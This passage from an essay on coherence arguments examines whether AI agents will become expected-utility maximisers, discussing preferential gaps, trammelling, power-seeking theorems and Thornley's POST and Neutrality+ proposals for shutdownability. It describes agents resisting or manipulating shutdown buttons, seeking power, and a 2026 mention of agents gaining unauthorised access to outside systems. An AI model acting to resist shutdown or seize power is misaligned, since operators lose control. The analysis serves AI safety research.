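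Wentworth and Lorell apply this to a single agent by modelling it as a committee of subagents, each of which maximises its own utility and has a veto. The agent prefers one option to another only if every subagent does. In their example, the subagents John and David share a pizza. They start with cheese and get three offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, which they accept only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair therefore have a preferential gap between mushroom and anchovy, and the gap remains if mushroom is replaced with pepperoni.

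Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these two vetoes. A mushroom pizza could then become an anchovy pizza and later a pepperoni one. Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how likely each offer is. If all five toppings are equally likely every time, the chances of ending up with each pizza are as follows.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | With the two vetoes | Without the two vetoes | With the randomised contract |
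|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Dropping both vetoes makes anchovy less likely, and David likes anchovy. He still gains on balance here, but he could lose if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. With these odds, John always gives up his veto, and a single draw when they sign decides whether David gives up his, with probability 7/9. Anchovy is then exactly as likely as before, and 4.8 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni, a change they both want.

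The pair now behave like a single maximiser. Doubling David's utilities and adding John's gives 0 for cheese, 4 for mushroom, 7 for pepperoni, 7 for anchovy and 12 for sausage. An agent with these utilities could make every choice the pair make under the contract, using the draw to settle the tie between pepperoni and anchovy.

The general argument concerns trios of states in which the agent prefers one state to another but has no preference between either of them and the third. According to Wentworth and Lorell, whenever such a trio exists, some randomised contract can move probability from the worse of the two ranked states to the better one without changing the third's probability. If no such trio exists, one can sort the states into groups, with no preferences within a group and a clear ranking between groups, and number the groups in order to get a utility function. So an agent that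 has signed every contract worth signing will be a utility maximiser.

These numbers only rank the states. To get expected utilities for gambles, one has to assume that the subagents were already expected-utility maximisers. The argument is therefore about completeness, and doesn't predict what an agent with cyclic or Allais preferences will do. But it lends some support to premise 5. Wentworth and Lorell leave open which utility function an agent with many gaps in its preferences would end up with, and treat the choice as a bargaining problem between the subagents. Testing the original agent would not have revealed the result of that bargaining.

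The argument's proponents also acknowledge weaknesses in it. John and David, oddly, ignore the future when they consider each offer but think carefully about it when they sign the contract. They must also agree on how likely the offers are, or they may not find odds that suit them both.

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), Wentworth applied the argument to a shutdown button. Suppose an agent prefers one outcome with the button unpressed to another, and has a gap between each of these and an outcome with the button pressed. It could commit to sometimes trading the worse unpressed outcome for the pressed one, and sometimes the pressed outcome for the better unpressed one. With the right probabilities, the button is as likely to end up pressed as before. But the agent now causes some presses and prevents others, so the operators have lost control of the button.

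### Does the agent need a contract?

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, EJT objected that the argument assumes the committee considers each offer by itself and refuses anything that any subagent dislikes. An agent with the same preference gaps could instead follow the policy of never settling for less than an option it has turned down or could still get. If it has a mushroom pizza and knows that a pepperoni offer will follow the anchovy one, it takes the anchovy to get the pepperoni. This secures the improvement that the contract was meant to provide, without the agent completing its preferences in advance.

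An agent that doesn't look ahead may keep the mushroom pizza and miss the pepperoni. But it won't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. An agent that does look ahead can avoid the loss. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore hard to satisfy together in the case of gaps.

Wentworth and Lorell anticipated part of this, suggesting that a designer with foresight, or a training process, might complete the preferences of an agent that lacks foresight. EJT replied that completing them doesn't always help. Suppose the agent will face one of two pumps, each with probability 0.5. In the first, it misses out on an improved A if it chooses A. In the second, it misses out on an improved B if it chooses B. If it chooses A with probability p, its chance of a loss is 0.5p + 0.5(1−p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first pump instead has probability 0.6, making the agent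 always choose B reduces the chance of a loss to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the policy.

Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which offers will come. John and David don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni after they accept the anchovy. EJT treats their decision as a choice between gambles. If there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer and the agent would accept it with probability p, then taking the anchovy gives a 0.5p chance of ending up with pepperoni and otherwise leaves the agent with anchovy. The agent can compare this gamble with the mushroom pizza, and it avoids a dominated strategy whether it prefers one of them or has a preferential gap between them.

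The pizza numbers support both sides to some extent. An agent that compares whole plans can see that sticking to the vetoes is worse than following the randomised contract, by both David's utilities and John's, so it will reject the vetoes without needing to sign anything. But if it can mix plans at random, every plan that cannot be improved on by both utilities at once also maximises some weighted sum of the two, so an expected-utility maximiser could have picked the same plan.

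### Trammelling

The worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, is that an agent's past choices or commitments will close its preferential gaps, so that it comes to act as if its preferences were complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that this process is limited and that in many situations it doesn't happen at all.

The argument depends on the difference between what an agent's preferences permit and what it happens to choose. Petersen imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its preferences would also have allowed it to choose the water. Similarly, a maximiser that valued two options equally would have to take whichever one came with an extra dollar, but an agent that can't compare them may still take the other.

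The effect of facing many choices depends on how much the agent knows about them. Petersen argues that an agent that has considered all the choices it might face keeps its gaps, because it selects one permitted plan at the start and then carries it out. Petersen acknowledges that this argument is conceptual. The formal results concern agents that run into choices they never considered. If those choices bring no new outcomes, the agent can still pick arbitrarily among the options that were acceptable at the start, so no trammelling occurs. If they bring new outcomes, some trammelling occurs. For example, an agent that has swapped the egg for the album, believing this to be final, must refuse a surprise offer of the egg less $1, although it has no preference between that offer and the album.

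Petersen also proves a limit on this kind of trammelling. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options exactly when they belong to the same class. Then, however many choices the agent faces, it may always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. These are roughly the best options in each class.

The condition about classes excludes the pizza example. John and David can compare cheese with either mushroom or anchovy, but they can't compare mushroom with anchovy, so the toppings don't divide into separate classes. The coin-collecting agents fit the condition better, since their runs divide into classes by length. But the theorem also excludes chance events, and an agent that might resist shutdown is usually choosing between gambles over how long it will run.

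In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the proposal moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent somehow selects a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences. If the plan has the shutdown button unpressed, the agent will keep the operators from pressing it. Another commenter made a similar point with the sweetening pump, in which the agent can get the gain only by first accepting the incomparable option. If the button is unpressed in its current option and pressed in the incomparable one, the agent will reliably interfere with the button.

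Petersen replied that the set of permitted options hasn't changed, and that an agent which doesn't mind which of them it gets has no reason to shift probability between them. He agreed that this isn't enough by itself to make an agent accept shutdown, and said that the rest of EJT's proposal adds further requirements. This seems right. Petersen's results show that an agent with gaps may remain different from a maximiser when it faces new choices, but operators also need to know what it will do with the button while carrying out its current plan. Wentworth wrote in *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that he was still unsure whether Petersen had solved the problem.

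EJT replies in the comments there that trammelling can turn gaps into strict preferences but can't reverse a strict preference the agent already has. If training has made the agent strictly prefer leaving the button alone, closing its gaps won't change that. A later section examines whether training can instil this preference.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, EJT also points out what he calls a serious limitation of his own position. An agent that prefers x to y usually has a reason to protect that preference, because if it came to prefer y, it would make choices that are bad by its current preferences. But if an agent with a gap between x and y came to prefer x, it would choose x, and its current preferences don't count against that choice. EJT mentions an argument by Tim Williamson that closing a gap would often lead the agent to make other choices it now disprefers, but says the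 short version didn't convince him. He also suggests training agents to value their present pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on it.

So even if an agent has no incentive to close its preferential gaps, it might still close them, because nothing obvious prevents it. Wentworth noticed the same thing about EJT's counterexamples, in which the agent is always indifferent between keeping its gaps and completing its preferences.

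### How strong is the pressure?

The philosopher Bales considers all four axioms together and doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation completely. He begins with organisations that remain exploitable despite competing hard. For example, a three-member company board may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by majority vote, even if each member has consistent preferences. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other benefits. Bales doesn't claim that the comparison proves much, and a board can't edit its members' preferences as an AI might edit its own. But a board could change its voting rule, and the threat of money pumps doesn't seem to make boards do so.

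His main argument is based on the benefits and drawbacks of consistency. An agent can lose money to a money pump only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right goods to trade. Most exploitation instead relies on fraud, threats or superior knowledge, and an agent that obeys every axiom is still open to these. The effort spent on making preferences consistent could also go into something else, such as better financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when an agent represents the world in fine detail.

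Bales adds that greater intelligence may make consistency harder, because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict. Some researchers have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. (Whether language models become more consistent as they grow is a separate empirical question, which a later section covers.)

Violations of continuity may be especially stable. Bales imagines an AI that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so would accept a fixed finite loss to avoid any chance of it. A con artist might ask this system for £100 and promise an infinite benefit in return. Since the offer might be a lie, the system would have to consider whether the £100 had a better use. It would probably decline, so it has little reason to give up its absolute priority.

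Bales is more sympathetic to the argument for completeness. He suspects that a money pump against preferential gaps succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI will behave. Overall, he concludes that exploitability probably pushes AI systems towards expected utility theory, mainly in situations that they often face and where exploitation is a serious risk. An agent could respond to that pressure and still violate the theory in unusual situations, such as a one-off decision about its own shutdown.

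Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues for a pressure rather than a guaranteed outcome. She points out that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She doesn't think this settles the matter for AI, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took people far longer. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written primarily by Grace, lists the conditions under which an agent would reform itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve attention, and the agent has to care about it and be able to change its preferences. If any of these conditions fails, the pressure may have no effect.

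Grace was responding to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had argued that becoming an expected-utility maximiser needn't change an agent's behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales agrees, and the argument applies even to agents that trade in circles, like the ice-cream buyer in EJT's example.

Grace replies that the agent's actual preferences are what matter. Her example is a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evenings only. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 would have bought. Although one could invent a utility function that favours this sequence, if the bot really just wants a good membership and more money for its user, its own preferences give it a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to make agents waste less effort and pursue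 their goals more forcefully, which is part of why she thinks the pressure adds at least slightly to the risk.

### Which way would the agent change?

In a footnote, Grace says it isn't clear that a truly inconsistent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, although she guesses that such agents often do. The AI Impacts page suggests one reason for doubt, which is that an agent that loses money through a cycle might conclude that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of trades it judged to be good.

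The academic who paid $20 for each of three swaps, only to get her own contract back, is in this position. She would rather have the $60, so the swaps look like a mistake, but she also thinks each swap was worth more than $20, which makes the money look well spent. Her preferences support both conclusions, and she can't use them to choose between the two without already favouring one. Richardson, another commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post, concludes that a cyclic agent may not care about its losses at all. He expects advanced agents to lack cyclic preferences because something outside them has penalised the losses.

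Even an agent that wants to reform its preferences has to choose how. The academic can break her cycle by giving up any one of her three preferences, and each choice leads her to rank a different contract first. If she stops preferring the assistant post to the full professorship, she ends up valuing rank above salary. If she stops preferring the full professorship to the associate post, she ranks the associate post first.

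Grace expects most reforms to be modest. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a new, unrelated desire. This counts against the more alarming versions of premise 5, in which the agent ends up with goals nobody would recognise.

The creature's range of acceptable prices has the same structure as a preferential gap, and for some gaps even a modest reform would have serious consequences. If a coin-collecting agent settles on any exchange rate between short and long runs, however moderate, it will pay for a longer run whenever the price is low enough. The agent then loses the property that the developers wanted, even if its taste in coins stays the same.

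### Three routes to consistency

The five premises describe an agent that changes itself. A training process could also make an agent consistent, or a consistent successor could replace it. Grace distinguishes similar routes, and each requires a different version of the premises.

| Premise | The agent modifies itself | Training penalises losses | A successor replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The violation has a cost | By the agent's own preferences | In reward, in situations that occur during training | To whoever chooses the successor, or in competition |
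| 2. Someone notices | The agent | Nobody has to, as long as reward falls | The builder, or nobody if competition decides |
| 3. Someone can make the change | The agent | The training process | The builder |
| 4. The change produces a maximiser | The agent prefers this to adopting a policy that avoids the losses | Training finds consistent preferences before it finds such a policy | The builder or the market favours consistent preferences over such a policy |
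| 5. The new goals are untested | Yes, unless developers repeat their tests | Only if training continues after the tests | Only if nobody tests the successor properly |

Self-modification requires the most of the agent. It has to find the violation, care about it and have access to whatever produces its preferences. It must also reject the easier solution of keeping its preferences and choosing more carefully, which involves no sacrifice if the violation is a gap in its preferences. Bales says it is unclear whether we should expect AI systems to modify themselves for this reason. However, this route fits premise 5 best, because the change could happen after the developers have finished testing.

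Training requires much less of the agent, because a cyclic agent will receive less reward and training will change it even if it has no view about its losses. Wentworth and Lorell's combination of a far-sighted designer and a short-sighted agent makes most sense in this setting. EJT accepts that ordinary training methods might make gaps hard to preserve, but regards this as an engineering problem that coherence arguments don't settle. Wentworth suspects that no one-dimensional reward signal can produce a gap. The coin-collecting agents are some evidence against this, since they learned their pattern of choices from rewards, though only in small grids.

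Training can remove only those violations that reduce reward in the situations it includes. An agent that never meets a money pump in training could keep its cyclic preferences indefinitely. Developers who test the finished model are testing whatever preferences training left it with. The danger returns if the model keeps learning after deployment, or if the tests omit the situations in which its new preferences matter.

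Whether a successor has consistent preferences depends largely on who builds it. Human developers may want a consistent system for their own reasons, and they don't need the old system to agree. An AI that designs its own successor may have a reason to leave the inconsistency in place. Bales gives the example of an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to remove one of these preferences. Suppose it makes the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then spend resources to swap C for A, which makes things worse by the first AI's preferences.

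## Does an agent have to maximise expected utility to seek power?

Maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to seek power, but both schools tend to assume that the two go together. One fears that agents will turn into consistent maximisers, and the other hopes that certain violations of expected utility theory will stop them from behaving like maximisers.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

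Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the best-known formal argument for the link in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider agents that move between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects as much reward as possible.

Their main example is a small graph. At the start, the agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can't reverse this choice. If it shuts down, it stays in one state forever. In the left room, it can settle in one state, or alternate between that state and another where it can't stay. In the right room, it can settle in either of two states.

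Suppose the agent maximises its average reward over infinite time, so that only the state it settles in matters. It could settle in four states: shutdown, one in the left room and two in the right room. If we draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, shutdown will be the best of the four a quarter of the time. If the right room had 100 states to settle in, shutdown would be best less than 1% of the time.

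The proof itself doesn't assume random rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to settle, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one state in the right room means the agent should go right instead. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on. Some reward functions that favour staying on have no partner that favours shutdown, because one that favours the other state in the right room will still favour it after the swap. By "most reward functions", Turner and colleagues mean that among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards between the states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

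They measure a state's power by how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 1/2, the average of a single draw. Each of the two states in the right room scores 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other end points. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

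Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this result covers only optimal policies in finite environments and assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. A move that brings more power isn't always the best one. In one of their examples, a detour gives the agent access to three end points, but a more direct route to two of them is better for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

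### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They reduce Pac-Man to three outcomes: the ghost catches the player, the player gets a cherry, or the player gets an apple. They then assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six possible ways, and compare several kinds of agent:

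- A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility.
- A minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest.
- A noisy chooser usually picks a better outcome over a worse one, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of the utility.
- A satisficer picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, which here means a utility of at least 3.

The table shows how often each agent survives. Each row covers two of the six assignments.

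| Utility of being caught | Maximiser | Minimiser | Noisy chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the noisy chooser all favour survival under four of the six assignments. The satisficer favours survival under two and is evenly split under the other four, so it never favours death.

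The minimiser still obeys expected utility theory, because it maximises the expected value of the negative of the utility function it was given. The satisficer violates the theory's independence axiom, which requires a preference between two outcomes to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. It always takes an outcome worth 10 over one worth 0. But mixing each of these half and half with another outcome worth 10 gives gambles with expected utilities of 10 and 5. Both are good enough, so the satisficer picks between them at random.

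What these agents have in common is that they are retargetable, meaning that one can redirect their choices by rearranging some setting, such as a utility function or the rewards used in training. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that an agent with setting θ chooses an outcome in the set A. The agent is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

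In the Pac-Man example, A contains only the ghost, B contains the two fruits, and φ could swap the ghost's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n such rearrangements always lead to different settings, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. They also prove that the tendency holds for every way of choosing that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided the larger set contains copies of the smaller one. This result covers quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options.

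The theorem about expected utilities doesn't cover the risk-weighted agent, which also considers each outcome's rank within a gamble. But each move in this game has a guaranteed outcome, and the risk-weighted agent ranks guaranteed outcomes just as an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would. It therefore avoids the ghost whenever that maximiser would, even though it violates independence elsewhere.

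Other violations can be equally irrelevant to survival. An agent that prefers cherries to apples, apples to oranges and oranges to cherries has cyclic preferences, but it still avoids the ghost if it prefers any fruit to being caught. An agent that puts a user's file before any amount of money could be harder to shut down than an ordinary maximiser. If shutdown increased the risk to the file at all, no payment would make the agent accept it. So knowing that an agent violates the theory, but not where, gives no assurance that it will accept shutdown.

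An agent that walks into the ghost whatever the utilities isn't retargetable in this way. But an agent that ignores every instruction wouldn't be useful, and Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to produce more retargetable agents. An agent could still be flexible about its tasks while its attitude to shutdown stays fixed, which is roughly the aim of POST.

An agent can also be retargetable without having a motive to seek power. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random gets a fruit two-thirds of the time, and it counts as retargetable because no setting makes it favour the ghost, but it isn't trying to keep its options open. The theorem can be used to predict which outcomes agents tend to choose, but not why they choose them.

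### Maximisers that don't seek power

Maximising expected utility isn't enough to make an agent goal-directed, as AI Impacts explains. Rohin Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour isn't goal-directed in any worrying sense.

A utility maximiser can be harmless, as a pocket calculator shows. A working calculator perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it gives the right answer whenever someone enters a sum while it is on, and 0 to every other history. Preventing its owner from switching it off would not increase its utility, because a history in which nobody enters another sum also gets a utility of 1.

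This example treats whole histories as outcomes, which one could object to. If only the final state of the world counts, the axioms do rule out some behaviour, but an agent that satisfies them may still have harmless preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent in Turner and colleagues' graph that values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. It shuts itself down immediately without violating any of the axioms.

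In an example from Turner and Tadepalli, whether an agent tends to stay alive depends on what it cares about, even if it is a perfect maximiser. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down first. If the agent cares only about which action it takes, most reward functions will make it choose one of the other four and die, but if it cares about how the game ends, most will make it climb down.

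The warning about AI therefore needs the premise that the agent cares how its actions affect the world. Grace's reply to Shah, that an agent's actual preferences are what matter, relies on a similar premise. Training may well make the premise true, because developers often reward systems for getting results, and a system that keeps returning to where it started gets fewer of them. But this is a reason to worry about what the system has learned to want, and it would also apply to a system with some inconsistent preferences.

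### What the critics leave standing

The power-seeking theorems are meant to support the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means. Thorstad argues that this thesis combines claims that need separate support. Power may be useful for a wide range of goals without a wide range of agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue some power without pursuing enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

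One of Thorstad's objections to the theorems is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of connected, harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this conclusion, developers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we instead expect a sophisticated agent to see that all these states are much the same, we can learn little from counting states about whether it will avoid an ordinary shutdown.

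This is a serious problem for any prediction based on counting. The number of states depends on how the modeller divides up the world, much as the number of violations depends on how an evaluator lists the outcomes. But Dreamland wouldn't tempt an agent that wants something it can get only outside, such as money or the completion of a task. So we need to know something about what an agent values to predict what it will do.

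Thorstad also objects to reasoning from shuffled reward functions to real agents. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, a well-trained agent that accepts shutdown may not have turned out that way by luck. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

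How reassuring this is depends on how well training works. Thorstad thinks capable language models understand human values well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do while carrying out a long task.

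Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* asks what would follow if an agent's desires were random, an assumption that an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, grants for the sake of argument. Gallow finds that rationality would still bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.) According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but denies that this is a bias towards disempowering people. Getting rid of people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that one can't predict dangerous power-seeking without assuming more about what the agent wants.

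Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is somewhat more sympathetic. He formalises the idea that power is useful for many goals and concludes that it contains at least an element of truth. But he warns that the idea may not help much with prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring. An agent that seized a data centre, for example, might gain computing capacity but lose the cooperation of the people who run it.

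These criticisms don't affect the mathematics. In environments with the right structure, more of the shuffled goals favour keeping options open than closing them, and Turner and Tadepalli's result still shows that this doesn't require maximisation. The criticisms do undermine the step from counting goals to predicting what a particular trained agent will probably do, and the further step to catastrophe. But Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophe, and an agent can seek power on a much smaller scale. An agent that disables its off switch to finish a task is seeking power, even if humanity is in no danger.

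### What drives power-seeking

The theorems and the objections to them suggest that power-seeking depends on features of agents that the axioms don't cover, most obviously concern for the long term. Suppose the agent in the small graph cares only about the reward at its next step. It then chooses between shutdown and the entrances to the two rooms. If rewards are random, shutdown is best a third of the time, however many states lie beyond the entrances. This short-sighted agent can obey all four axioms, while a satisficer can violate independence and still care about what happens a century from now.

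Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how much it values large quantities of resources. Thorstad describes a kind of misalignment he calls rapid swamping, in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. An agent whose utility levels off as its wealth grows gains less from each further dollar, but it still maximises expected utility. (A later section considers whether bounded utility makes agents safer.) An agent with Allais preferences, however, may always want more money. The risk-weighted agent, for instance, values every extra dollar equally.

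The agent also has to be able to plan. Turner and colleagues point out that it would be odd to credit people with the power to win the lottery just because some possible choice of ticket would win. They therefore suggest a second measure of power, based on the policies an agent knows how to find. Turner and Tadepalli make a related point using the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room. No change in its rewards can make it leave. Suppose a more capable algorithm can reach a sword a few rooms away, while the first room contains only a key. If the key is worth more, the agent may stay in the first room, but swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword.

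Planning can lead to this result even when an agent has no preference about where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent that picks a possible final screen at random and then works out how to reach it. It will probably leave the first room, because far more screens require leaving than staying. An agent that presses buttons at random might never get out. They compare the first agent to someone driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to someone turning the steering wheel at random.

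In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that training agents didn't yet pose a danger of power-seeking because the agents couldn't learn the complex actions needed to keep running against their designers' wishes. In 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, though nobody had shown that they consistently maximised expected utility.

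## Can gaps in an agent's preferences stop it from resisting shutdown?

Most violations of expected utility theory don't make an agent any more willing to accept shutdown, so anyone who hopes a violation will help has to say which one. Thornley's POST proposal is the most detailed answer. It gives the agent a preferential gap between any two runs that end in shutdown at different times.

He means it as a third line of defence. Developers would first try to build agents that always do what people want, and then agents that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, training may fail to teach an agent that delaying shutdown by manipulating its user counts as resistance but delaying it by doing good work doesn't. A lack of preference about run lengths is much simpler to describe, so he expects it to be easier to instil.

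### Exact indifference is a knife edge

An agent that was exactly indifferent about when it was shut down would also leave its shutdown button alone. But theorems by Soares and colleagues (2015) and Thornley (2024) suggest that developers will rarely get such an agent.

In the 2024 theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates, the agent can leave the button alone (with, say, a 50% chance that it gets pressed), try to prevent anyone from pressing it (10%), or press it (90%). The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what other options are available. It also assumes that the agent likes a higher chance of something it prefers, and doesn't mind shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between. The agent predicts its later choices and reasons back from them, and it cares only about what follows from its choice, not about having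 tampered with the button.

Such an agent will always try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will always press the button if it prefers what it expects after a press. In both cases, it is making the outcome it prefers more likely.

An agent with complete preferences will almost always either resist shutdown or seek it. Suppose it has no preference between shutting down now with five coins and running longer with eight. Because its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between the two, so adding one coin to the longer run would make it resist shutdown, and removing one would make it seek shutdown. The agent leaves the shutdown button alone only while the two options are exactly equal in value, and almost any change in its circumstances will make them unequal.

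Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on will end badly, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it tampered with the button after being asked to stop. The objection is fair, because the theorem doesn't show that well-meaning agents would resist shutdown. But POST is meant for cases where training has gone wrong and the agent doesn't care enough about such requests.

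### From POST to Neutrality+

Preferential gaps are less fragile than indifference because they can survive some improvements to one option. Thornley notes that everyday gaps, such as one between two flavours of ice cream, still disappear if one option gets much worse. POST requires a wider gap, in which no improvement to a longer trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a shorter one.

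Thornley argues that an agent that picks randomly between short and long runs need not pick randomly between resisting and allowing shutdown, because real choices are never between fixed run lengths. For example, resisting might bring a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step and a 99% chance at the step after, while allowing shutdown reverses these odds, so both times are possible either way. He argues that a competent agent never gives a run length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then raise it. So outside training, the agent always chooses between gambles that cover the same run lengths, and POST allows it to have preferences between those.

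The argument from POST to accepting shutdown then goes as follows:

1. If the agent has no preference between any short run and any long run, it has none between a gamble over short runs and a gamble over long runs.
2. A competent agent with no preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. If you don't mind which flavour of free ice cream a spinning wheel gives you, you won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel.
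3. The agent therefore won't pay to make one run length more likely than another.

Thornley calls the conclusion Neutrality, and earlier used the name Timestep Dominance for a similar condition. Under Neutrality, if option A is at least as good as option B given each possible shutdown time, and better given at least one, the agent chooses A, however the two options affect the probabilities of those times.

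Neutrality gives no verdict when A is better for short runs and B is better for long ones. An extension called Neutrality+ does. Write u_l(X) for the expected utility of option X given that the run has length l. An ordinary maximiser chooses X over Y when

Σ Pr(l | X)·u_l(X) > Σ Pr(l | Y)·u_l(Y),

and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ chooses X over Y when

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y).

The probabilities of the run lengths no longer affect the agent's choice. The agent behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down, although it may know that it can. It still maximises expected utility within each run length, and the proof assumes that its preferences there satisfy all four axioms.

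These assumptions don't determine how much weight the agent gives a gain in a short run relative to the same gain in a long run. Developers would set these weights by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles, such as an even chance of an extra dollar in a short run and an even chance of an extra dollar in a long one.

The proof also requires transitivity and a weak form of independence. Suppose X has a higher total than Y but is worse for some run length. Thornley constructs a gamble that is slightly worse than X for at least one length and better for none, but still has a higher total than Y. He then moves small, equal amounts of utility from one length to another, which leaves the agent indifferent, until the gamble is at least as good as Y for every length and better for some. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers X to the original gamble and prefers the adjusted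 gamble to Y, so by transitivity it prefers X to Y.

### Paying to block the button

Suppose training has gone badly and the agent cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown and make one paperclip now, or spend that time blocking the button. If it is still running at the next step, it will make two more. In Thornley's version of the case, the agent faces these chances:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
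|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

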